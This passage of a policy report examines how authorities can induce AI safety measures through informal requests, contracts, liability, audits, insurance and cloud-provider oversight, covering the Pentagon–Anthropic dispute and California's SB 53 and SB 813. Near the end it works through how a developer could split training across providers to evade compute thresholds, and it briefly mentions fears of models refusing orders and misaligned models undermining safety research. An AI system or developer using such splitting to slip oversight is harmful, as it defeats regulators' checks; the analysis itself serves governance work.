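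The Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the models after delivering them. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory send updates.

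Hegseth had also failed to give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court found this error harmless. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for not buying Claude, since a commander cannot depend on a tool that may refuse an order. That argument also applies to a contractor who builds Claude into a weapons system, but it is much weaker for one whose staff use Claude to draft reports. Many buyers who dislike a supplier's terms buy from someone else, and the Pentagon had other AI developers to choose from.

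Pollack (2026), in *Governance by Shakedown*, sees the dispute as part of a pattern in the second Trump administration, in which officials find a legal ground, use it to harm a particular target, and offer relief in return for concessions. In ordinary enforcement, officials usually investigate first and tie the remedy to the violation, whereas in a shakedown they punish first and make demands that have little to do with the stated ground. The Anthropic case is less clear on that last point than some of Pollack's others, because the Pentagon said it worried that Claude might refuse to do certain things, and it demanded that Anthropic stop restricting them. But if Hegseth had thought that Anthropic might deliberately sabotage military systems, a new contract term would not have made the company safe to deal with.

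Pollack also explains that officials can gain from threats that courts later strike down, because the harm comes before the ruling. When the administration issued orders against several large law firms in 2025, four sued and won. Another firm settled, and eight more settled before any order had named them. Together, the nine firms promised nearly $1 billion in free legal work. An AI developer whose business depends on a launch date has an even stronger reason to settle quickly.

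The designation under the supply-chain act remains in force, although Mondaq notes that contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured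 the executive.

If the Washington ruling stands, companies will have less protection when the government punishes them for refusing a demand than when it punishes them for speaking out. The court treated Anthropic's refusal as a business decision, which the First Amendment doesn't generally protect. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

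The case is a problem for anyone who wants officials to use their buying power to make AI safer, because the same contracts can reward a developer for adding safeguards or punish it for keeping them. In June 2026, while the Pentagon was still in court over limits it considered too strict, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models because it considered their safeguards too weak. A rule that lets officials apply pressure for good purposes will also cover officials with other purposes, so it needs to govern how officials may ask as well as what they may ask for.

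### Administrative guidance in Japan

Álvarez Ugarte finds that courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated regulatory threats as a legal problem, and describes the United States as the only jurisdiction with a rule against jawboning. But Japan has a broader rule, which applies whether or not speech is involved. Japanese ministries have long relied on *gyōsei shidō*, or "administrative guidance", in which officials ask a company to do something without issuing an order. Officials often had ways to put pressure on companies that refused. In 1965, the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production. When Sumitomo Metal refused, the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, and the company gave in.

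Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1994, accepts guidance as a normal part of government but puts limits on it:

- Officials must stay within their agency's responsibilities and rely on the company's voluntary cooperation. They must not treat it worse for refusing (Article 32).
- Officials who cannot use a licensing power, or don't intend to, must not push a company into complying by hinting that they might (Article 34).
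- They must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible for the request. If the company asks for this in writing, they must normally provide it (Article 35).
- Since 2015, officials who mention a licensing power have had to identify the legal provision and explain why it applies. A company can also ask an agency to stop some kinds of guidance that it believes go beyond the law (Articles 35 and 36-2).

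Japanese courts had already begun to set such limits. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that Tokyo could hold back a building permit while it urged a developer to reach an agreement with the neighbours, but only until the developer clearly refused to cooperate. In 1993 the court ruled against the city of Musashino, which had asked property developers for "donations" towards schools and was known to refuse water to those who did not follow its guidance.

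The court also overcame the problem of finality in 2005, when it let a man challenge an official recommendation that he abandon his plan to open a hospital. He was legally free to ignore the recommendation, but doing so would almost certainly have shut him out of the public health insurance system, and few hospitals can survive without it. An American court that reasoned this way could hear a challenge to an informal request if refusing it would almost certainly bring a serious penalty.

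These rules do not remove the pressure. The Act sets no penalty for an official who breaks them, and a company that needs the ministry's goodwill may not want to ask an official to put a request in writing, let alone sue. But the company at least knows it has the right to ask. OpenAI had no comparable right in June 2026, when it agreed to limit a model after a request that the government never published.

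### Five tests for a request

Critics of informal pressure mostly want officials to document it. Álvarez Ugarte proposes that officials keep records of their communications with companies and disclose them regularly. Brito wants government to be bound by rules it has announced in advance. Together with Japan's law and Wu's reasons for preferring threats to rules, these proposals suggest five tests that officials could meet without any new power to give orders.

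Suppose tests show that a new model can find flaws in the software that controls power stations, and officials want the developer to delay its release by two weeks while the stations' operators fix the flaws.

- **A written request.** The officials would send a letter, or confirm a telephone call in writing the same day. This would prevent the kind of dispute that followed the calls to Anthropic in June, when the two sides gave different accounts of what officials had asked for.
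- **Stated reasons.** The letter would describe the flaws well enough for the developer's engineers to reproduce the result. They might find that older models can do the same thing, in which case waiting would achieve little.
- **A named authority.** It would name the official responsible and any legal power the government might use if the developer refused. If there was no such power, the letter would say so.
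- **An end date.** The request would lapse after two weeks unless officials renewed it with fresh reasons. Wu's case for threats depends on this, since he defends them as a temporary measure for a period of uncertainty.
- **A route of review.** The developer could ask someone outside the agency, such as a judge or an inspector general, to look at the request within a few days.

Security officials reasonably object that a published letter about power stations would tell attackers where to look before the operators had finished their repairs. Even a letter that only confirmed a delay would encourage people to search for the reason. Publication might also reveal how an intelligence agency had learned of the danger. Developers may want secrecy too, and one that would quietly agree to wait might refuse if its customers and investors would hear about it.

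But most of these safeguards do not require immediate publication. The officials could give the letter to the developer and a congressional committee at once, then publish it after the repairs with sensitive details removed. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, telling the manufacturer first and the public later. Officials could also regularly publish how many requests they had made and how many companies had refused, which would reveal very little about any one model.

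Review is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The reviewer would need security clearance, technical help and enough independence to tell a powerful official that the evidence is weak. The reviewer would have to work fast, because a decision that takes a month is useless to a developer that officials have asked to wait two weeks. Customers who lose access to the model cannot ask for a review, because they do not know about the request.

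Officials may also avoid a demanding procedure by phoning the company instead. Congress could discourage this by barring agencies from penalising a company that ignores an unwritten request, as Japan's law does for refusals in general. The company would still have to prove that it was penalised for ignoring the request, and an official with broad discretion can usually give another reason for the penalty.

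## How can a voluntary measure be made to bind?

A company that agrees to an informal request can usually back out later without breaking any law. An authority can make the promise harder to abandon by tying it to something that courts or markets already enforce, such as a contract, a liability rule or an insurance policy. The company can still refuse at the start, but it loses money if it agrees and then breaks the promise.

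Suppose an authority wants a developer to spend $10 million on moving its model weights to isolated computers that only a few employees can use. The developer will agree if doing so brings benefits or avoids losses worth more than $10 million. Some of the methods governments use today are worth far less than that to a developer.

### Safety terms in government contracts

A government can make safety measures a condition of buying a developer's products. If the developer breaks the terms, the government can withhold payment, sue or end the contract. This usually needs no new statute, because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to bid.

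Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, shows how a contract can tie money to results. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the Food and Drug Administration authorised or approved the vaccine. Moderna's contract offered extra money for timely delivery. A separate regulator judged the vaccines, so neither the companies nor the officials buying them could declare them good enough.

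The programme also paid a manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, to reserve space in its Baltimore factory, regardless of how many usable doses the factory made. In early 2021 the company had to discard about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of contamination. An AI contract like Pfizer's might hold back part of the price until outside testers had tried and failed to copy the model weights, whereas one like Emergent's would pay the developer for having a security team.

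The developer in the example needs a contract that earns it at least $10 million in profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's filing to go public, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that margin, the contract would have to bring in about $91 million, or half a day of Anthropic's revenue. The threshold may be lower, because serving one more customer costs little once a company has trained its model. If half of the extra revenue were profit, a $20 million contract would be enough.

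Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025 was large enough on either assumption. But at an 11% margin it would have earned the company $22 million, far too little to cover a launch delay that loses $130 million in sales. Government contracts can therefore pay for moderately expensive precautions but not very expensive ones, unless many agencies ask for the same thing. The developer must move its weights only once, so ten agencies with identical terms can spread the cost across their contracts.

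The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has been writing common terms of this kind. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and told contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. The clause was meant to protect government users, but the law firm Baker Botts found that it would have overridden sellers' own safety policies. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and took priority over any conflicting commercial terms, so it could have removed some of the limits that developers had placed on their models.

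The GSA proposed a narrower version of the clause on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it scales back the sweeping licence, protects trade secrets and gives a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends the contract for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development for contractors that use language models to process government data. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Its main purpose is to protect the government's data, so a developer could achieve that and still sell a model that helps criminals attack power stations.

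Safety terms can also bind a company that has no control over the model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a document-analysis tool that runs on another company's AI model. Under the March draft, the firm would have had to certify that the model's developer complied with the whole clause, even though the firm had bought access under standard online terms it could not negotiate. If the developer refused to change anything, the firm would have had to give up the contract or certify compliance it could not check.

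A contract also reflects what the buyer wants, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits. Most of a contract's terms end when the contract does, so a state that wants lasting security has to keep buying. It also has to be willing to stop if the developer breaks the terms, but a threat to stop is weak when officials depend on the model and have no good substitute.

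### Rewards for meeting a standard

Governments can also offer legal advantages that cost them little. A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets a stated standard. The developer in the example might agree to isolate its model weights if a certificate for doing so reduced what it expected to pay in court.

California considered a generous version of this in Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), but the law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers much less protection. In March 2025, the bill gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). By May, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable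 care, which a plaintiff could try to disprove. Under the final text, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Suppose the developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion after an accident, so its expected liability is $20 million. Suppose also that the $10 million is an annual cost and that the presumption would reduce the expected liability by 40% and the final rule by 10%. (All these figures are invented, and they leave out any accidents that the security measure itself would prevent.)

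| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect of certification or audit | Expected saving | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity from civil claims | $20 million | Yes |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | $8 million | No |
| Final law | Relevant evidence | $2 million | No |

A developer will accept the measure for the legal protection alone only if that protection removes at least half of its expected liability. The final law probably changes little, since a company could already have tried to show a court that it had passed an independent audit.

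Immunity would have been a stronger incentive, but if the certifier missed a serious flaw, the people harmed by it could not have recovered their losses from the developer. The developer would also have had less reason to fix flaws that were not on the certifier's list, because it would no longer pay for the accidents they caused. A presumption is a reasonable compromise in principle, although the example suggests that it may be too weak an incentive to persuade a developer to take an expensive measure.

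The final version of SB 813 does more to organise auditors than to reward developers. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must also set procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in an audit report. A company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. No developer has to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable.

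Newsom also signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also banned them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final summary doesn't include this rule, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later still has a reason to be lenient.

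The software industry association BSA objected to SB 813 because it thought policymakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before building a system to oversee the verifiers. It also warned that the state might favour particular test methods too early. AI testing changes quickly, but the law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. If California had waited until audits were clearly necessary, it might have needed auditors years before it could tell good ones from bad ones.

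Developers may also want protection from antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety. The US Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and state whether it currently intends to challenge it, but its answer does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A 1984 federal law offers joint research ventures more certainty. If the partners notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. Developers that share methods for testing models might qualify, but a joint promise to delay releases probably would not.

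Faster permits are another possible reward, since developers are building enormous data centres. A state could speed up its review of a power connection for a company that agreed to isolate its model weights. If each week saved was worth $2 million to the developer, it would accept the $10 million measure in exchange for a review five weeks shorter. The state should attach the security terms to the permit itself, because once the data centre is running, the developer would otherwise lose nothing by dropping the measure.

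### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company that makes a public promise about safety may become liable even if it gets no contract or reward in return. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A developer does not have to tell its customers that it keeps its model weights on isolated computers, but if it makes that claim falsely, the FTC can act.

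A first case usually leads to an order rather than a fine, but violating the order can be very expensive. In 2012 Facebook accepted a legally binding FTC order after the agency accused it of deceiving users in its voluntary statements about privacy. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation into AI developers that summer. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and will probably consider harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación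 sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that these cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With such records, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff did.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI. An investigation does not mean that either company broke the law, and the FTC may decide that the incidents involved no deception. It can also bring a case over an unfair practice without showing that a company broke a promise.

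On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The courts have not yet decided whether this is true. If the states win, developers will have to be more careful about calling a product safe, although the cases concern harm to users and not the theft of model weights or attacks on infrastructure.

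Deception law works best for claims about facts. Under the Accord, companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and a company that falsely claimed to have done so would be easy to catch. A statement that a company "will aim" to review its controls is much harder to call false. Even a definite promise is generally deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it at the time. Anthropic could argue that it meant its pledge to pause development and later had good reasons to withdraw it.

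Companies may also doubt that the FTC will treat them alike. The New York Times notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has aligned the agency with President Trump's priorities, and Infobae reports that he also helps to lead a presidential task force that has told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents with their AI agents. Some developers may share less with voluntary evaluators if those evaluators have to hand their records to investigators.

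Investors can also sue. When a company first sells shares to the public, American law makes it liable for important false statements in its registration document, and investors do not have to prove that it meant to mislead them. For most other public statements, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. A developer would therefore take a serious legal risk if its registration document described isolated computers that it had never installed.

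Anthropic published its registration document in October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks, including the possibility that misaligned models could undermine the company's own safety research. Such warnings inform investors, but they also protect Anthropic, because an investor who has read that safeguards may fail can hardly claim that the company hid the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the document as promising embedded evaluators while making any slowdown depend on the whole industry. On that reading, Anthropic was careful about what it promised investors, who can sue the company.

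Shareholders' lawsuits also often don't protect the people a safety measure is meant to protect. A shareholder can claim for a fall in the share price but not for the harm a stolen model does to a hospital. Investors have no loss to claim for if a developer saves money by neglecting security and nothing goes wrong while they own the shares.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

A statute can make a company's own safety framework enforceable even if the framework has misled no one. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If a developer's framework states that its model weights are on isolated computers, the state has to prove only that the computers are not isolated, not that customers relied on the statement.

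SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can still change its framework, but if the change is important, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then see whether a commitment has become weaker.

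SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for a large AI developer. A developer that promised a $10 million security measure and then skipped it would save $9 million even after paying the maximum fine for one violation. The fines would exceed the saving only if the state established more than ten violations. Bad publicity and embarrassed staff may matter more to the company than the fine, but then the law depends on motives that also support voluntary pledges.

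The European Union combines voluntary codes with much larger penalties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the matching duties in the AI Act. A provider that does not sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them. The Commission has indicated that it may ask non-signatories for more information, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

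Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Meta still had a duty to assess serious risks and secure its models even though it did not sign, whereas a company could avoid the White House pledges altogether by not signing.

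A large fine can remove the financial incentive to skip the security measure. Under the AI Act, a developer with annual revenue of $35 billion faces a maximum fine of about $1 billion. If skipping the measure raised the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the developer would expect to lose about as much as it saved. (thezvi gives $35 billion as Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, although the fine depends on the previous financial year.) The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing precaution, so the real deterrent is weaker, but it is still far stronger than California's.

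The code saves companies work because it gives them an easier way to comply with a law. A country without such a law can copy the code's text and ask developers to sign it, but signing would not save them any compliance work. Officials who want one particular precaution may also not get it from the code. A company might satisfy a general requirement to secure its weights by another method, and the Commission would have to show that this method was inadequate.

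### Auditors, customers and insurers

Private companies that are important enough to a developer can also require safety measures. A bank that wants to use an AI model can refuse to sign a contract until an independent auditor has checked the developer's security. An insurer can require the same audit before it covers the developer, or charge more without it. The developer has no legal duty to let the auditor in, but it loses a customer or pays a higher premium if it refuses.

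*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an audit should involve. Auditors would receive confidential information about the developer's models, computing, internal decisions and staff, and check the company's claims and practices. They would examine the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that a customer can tell a quick check from a deep one.

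- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives them more confidential information and a broader view of the company. The paper recommends it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 would require them to take still less on trust, but it is not yet feasible.
- Level 4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

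A bank that asked for level 2 could learn whether the model weights were on isolated computers, but not whether the developer had made an elaborate effort to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The bank's contract should therefore require new checks after major changes, since an annual certificate could describe a model that the bank no longer uses.

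Governments can create demand for these audits. The paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong terms for health and defence, and that they make frontier developers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. It also recommends that they decide insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary policies. If AI were clearly excluded, a developer would have to buy special cover, for which an insurer could demand an audit, or bear the losses itself.

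American nuclear operators share a mutual insurer that considers ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' plant inspections when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs an operator money even if the government does nothing. But the nuclear insurer can rely on inspectors with decades of experience at similar plants, while AI insurers have few comparable accidents from which to estimate the probability of a large claim.

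Insurance also covers only part of the risk. If the developer with a 1% annual chance of paying $2 billion has a policy with a $500 million limit, the insurer would pay an average of $5 million a year. It cannot afford a discount larger than that, even for a measure that removed the danger completely. Such a measure would also save the developer $15 million a year in expected uninsured losses. Together, the two savings would exceed the $10 million cost.

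Liability and insurance stop being enough when the harm exceeds what anyone can pay. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could pay a $2 billion judgement. A disaster that did $1 trillion in damage would exhaust both its insurance and its assets. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurance is therefore better at preventing moderate accidents than the disasters that worry governments most.

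Auditors have their own incentives. Some of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they would benefit from the market the paper proposes. The paper nevertheless warns that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". It recommends a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. California's new register is a small step in this direction, but developers can still choose and pay their auditors.

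Customers may also lack the power to insist on a safety measure. A hospital that needs the best available model cannot easily refuse to buy from a developer with millions of other customers. If a few large banks or a group of government agencies adopt the same audit requirement, the developer would lose much more business by refusing, and it can satisfy all of them with one audit.

### Will companies promise less?

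Companies have good reason to promise less if courts and regulators can enforce their promises. A developer might write that it "will" isolate its model weights when nobody can enforce the statement, but change this to "may consider" isolating them when each breach could cost it $1 million. A law intended to make promises reliable could therefore also make them weaker.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. This lets the company aim higher than the law requires without risking a fine whenever it falls short, but its most ambitious commitments may also be the hardest to enforce. In February 2026, two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and dropped its pledge to pause.

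But the compliance framework also assesses cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy currently sets no thresholds. Its main categories match the risks listed in the European code for signatories to assess. Anthropic might have covered these risks anyway, but the match suggests that legal requirements can broaden a company's commitments as well as make it cautious.

A modest promise can also prevent more harm than an ambitious one if the developer is more likely to keep it. Suppose a developer promises measures that would prevent 100 data thefts, but has only a 30% chance of carrying them out. The expected number of thefts prevented is 30. If a binding rule leads the developer to promise measures that would prevent only 40 thefts, but raises the chance to 90%, the expected number is 36. The objection is strongest when companies would have kept most of their voluntary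 promises, and the low scores for weight security give little reason to assume they would have.

How far companies retreat from specific commitments also depends on what they get in return. A developer that bids for a contract has a reason to offer strong security, because a vague offer may lose to a better one. It has no such incentive to describe its security on its website, where deception law makes a detailed claim riskier than silence. Legislators can limit this problem by listing the subjects that every framework must cover, as California does, but a company can still address each of them in general terms. To get a specific commitment to isolate the model weights, the authority has to require that measure by law or give the developer an incentive worth more than $10 million to offer it.

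## What can cloud providers and deployers be brought to do?

An authority that cannot get a safety measure from a developer can approach the companies that supply the developer or use its models. A cloud provider knows which customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and it can switch those chips off. Banks, hospitals and other deployers usually can't change a model, but they can limit what it does in their own systems and prepare for attackers who use it. Many of these deployers answer to regulators with strong legal powers. Orchestration theory predicts that this approach will work only if the companies are willing and able to help. Many cloud providers have a financial interest in the developers they would watch, which may make them less willing.

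### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. They propose that providers do four jobs:

- secure the models on their computers against theft;
- keep records of who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident;
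- verify who their customers are and whether they use the computers as they claim;
- enforce rules by slowing, pausing or ending a customer's access.

The proposal covers only the few customers large enough to train or run frontier models. One provider often serves several developers, so an authority would have fewer companies to deal with.

Cloud providers are already good at keeping records, because they need them for billing. Their security protects a careful customer against most opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues consider it almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Providers also can't protect developers from their own mistakes, such as giving too many employees permission to copy the model weights.

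A cloud provider can close a customer's account within minutes, but this stops everything the customer runs there, which might include a chatbot that hospitals rely on. Blocking one dangerous model is harder, because the provider usually can't see which models a customer is running. It has more control over models that it sells itself. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud service and could stop selling one of them.

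### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024 to find out what providers know about their customers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
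| Power use and network traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers collect it | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data and the model itself | No | The provider does not look |

A provider can often recognise a large training run without reading any code. During the run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one test on data from more than 3,000 workloads, software trained to use such signs identified with 95% accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model was running.

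That accuracy may not be enough in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than real customers would create. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its software is wrong 5% of the time. It will flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 of the other workloads. The provider would have to investigate further before it reported anyone.

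Cloud providers can't tell from power and traffic readings whether a developer trained its model on the genetics of viruses or ran a promised safety test, which are among the things officials most want to know. That information is in the developer's code and data. Providers' terms generally prevent them from looking at customers' data unless the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the system working.

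Confidential computing may eventually offer a way around this. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the cloud provider cannot read, then issue a signed statement about what ran there. A developer could use this to prove that it had tested a model without revealing the model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

### From chips and days to training compute

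A provider can estimate the size of a training run from its bills:

operations = number of chips × time × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use.

Heim and colleagues calculate that about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working for 90 days at 34% of their top speed, perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold New York uses to define a frontier model. That is 5.4 million chip-days (60,000 × 90), or about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day. A provider can use this rate to estimate how many operations a customer performs. A customer that rents 10,000 of the same chips for 100 days uses a million chip-days and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

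The 34% figure is an assumption, and it can determine whether the estimate puts a customer over the threshold. The 60,000 chips would perform about 7.4 × 10²⁵ operations in total at 25% of their top speed, and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Counters inside the chips can narrow this range. The estimate also covers everything the customer did, so a company that trained five smaller models could have the same bill as one that trained a single large model.

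### Splitting a run between providers

A developer that wants to avoid attention can split a training run among several providers. Suppose it needs the same 5.4 million chip-days but rents 20,000 chips from each of three providers for 90 days. Each provider counts 1.8 million chip-days, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and correctly concludes that the work it hosted is below 10²⁶, although the whole training run reaches that threshold.

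The developer could also use the three providers in turn, with 60,000 chips at each for 30 days. Each provider's total would be the same, but this version is easier to catch. A rule based on the rate of use would flag the customer despite the low total, because 60,000 chips would reach the threshold if they ran for 90 days. The same rule would miss a customer using 20,000 chips at each of the three providers at once.

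Splitting a training run across three places used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let them exchange it less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make splitting significantly more feasible, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try. Providers could look for split runs by checking for unusual traffic between their data centres, but they would have to share customer information with their competitors. Heim and colleagues warn that such sharing raises antitrust as well as privacy problems.

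A developer could split its work among cloud providers to stay below a computing threshold at each one. Seferis and Fist conclude that this can probably be detected, given what they consider realistic assumptions about providers' abilities (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*). Heim and colleagues add that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to avoid reaching it at any of them, and few providers have enough chips. But a developer that wants to exceed the threshold by 50% needs only two.

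In the simplest case, where a developer splits its work among three providers, an authority could detect this by collecting reports from every provider and adding them up. But it would have to know that the three customers were the same company, which is difficult if the developer has used three different names. A provider's refusal to serve a customer may also achieve little, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the customer can spread its work over other providers, including in other countries.

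### The American rule on customer identification

The US government has been planning since 2021 to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added that providers should report foreigners who used their services to train large models.

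In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report on large training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The commerce secretary could grant exemptions and prohibit or restrict customers from particular countries. In its announcement, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security mainly emphasized stopping foreign hackers from renting American servers, so AI safety was only part of the purpose.

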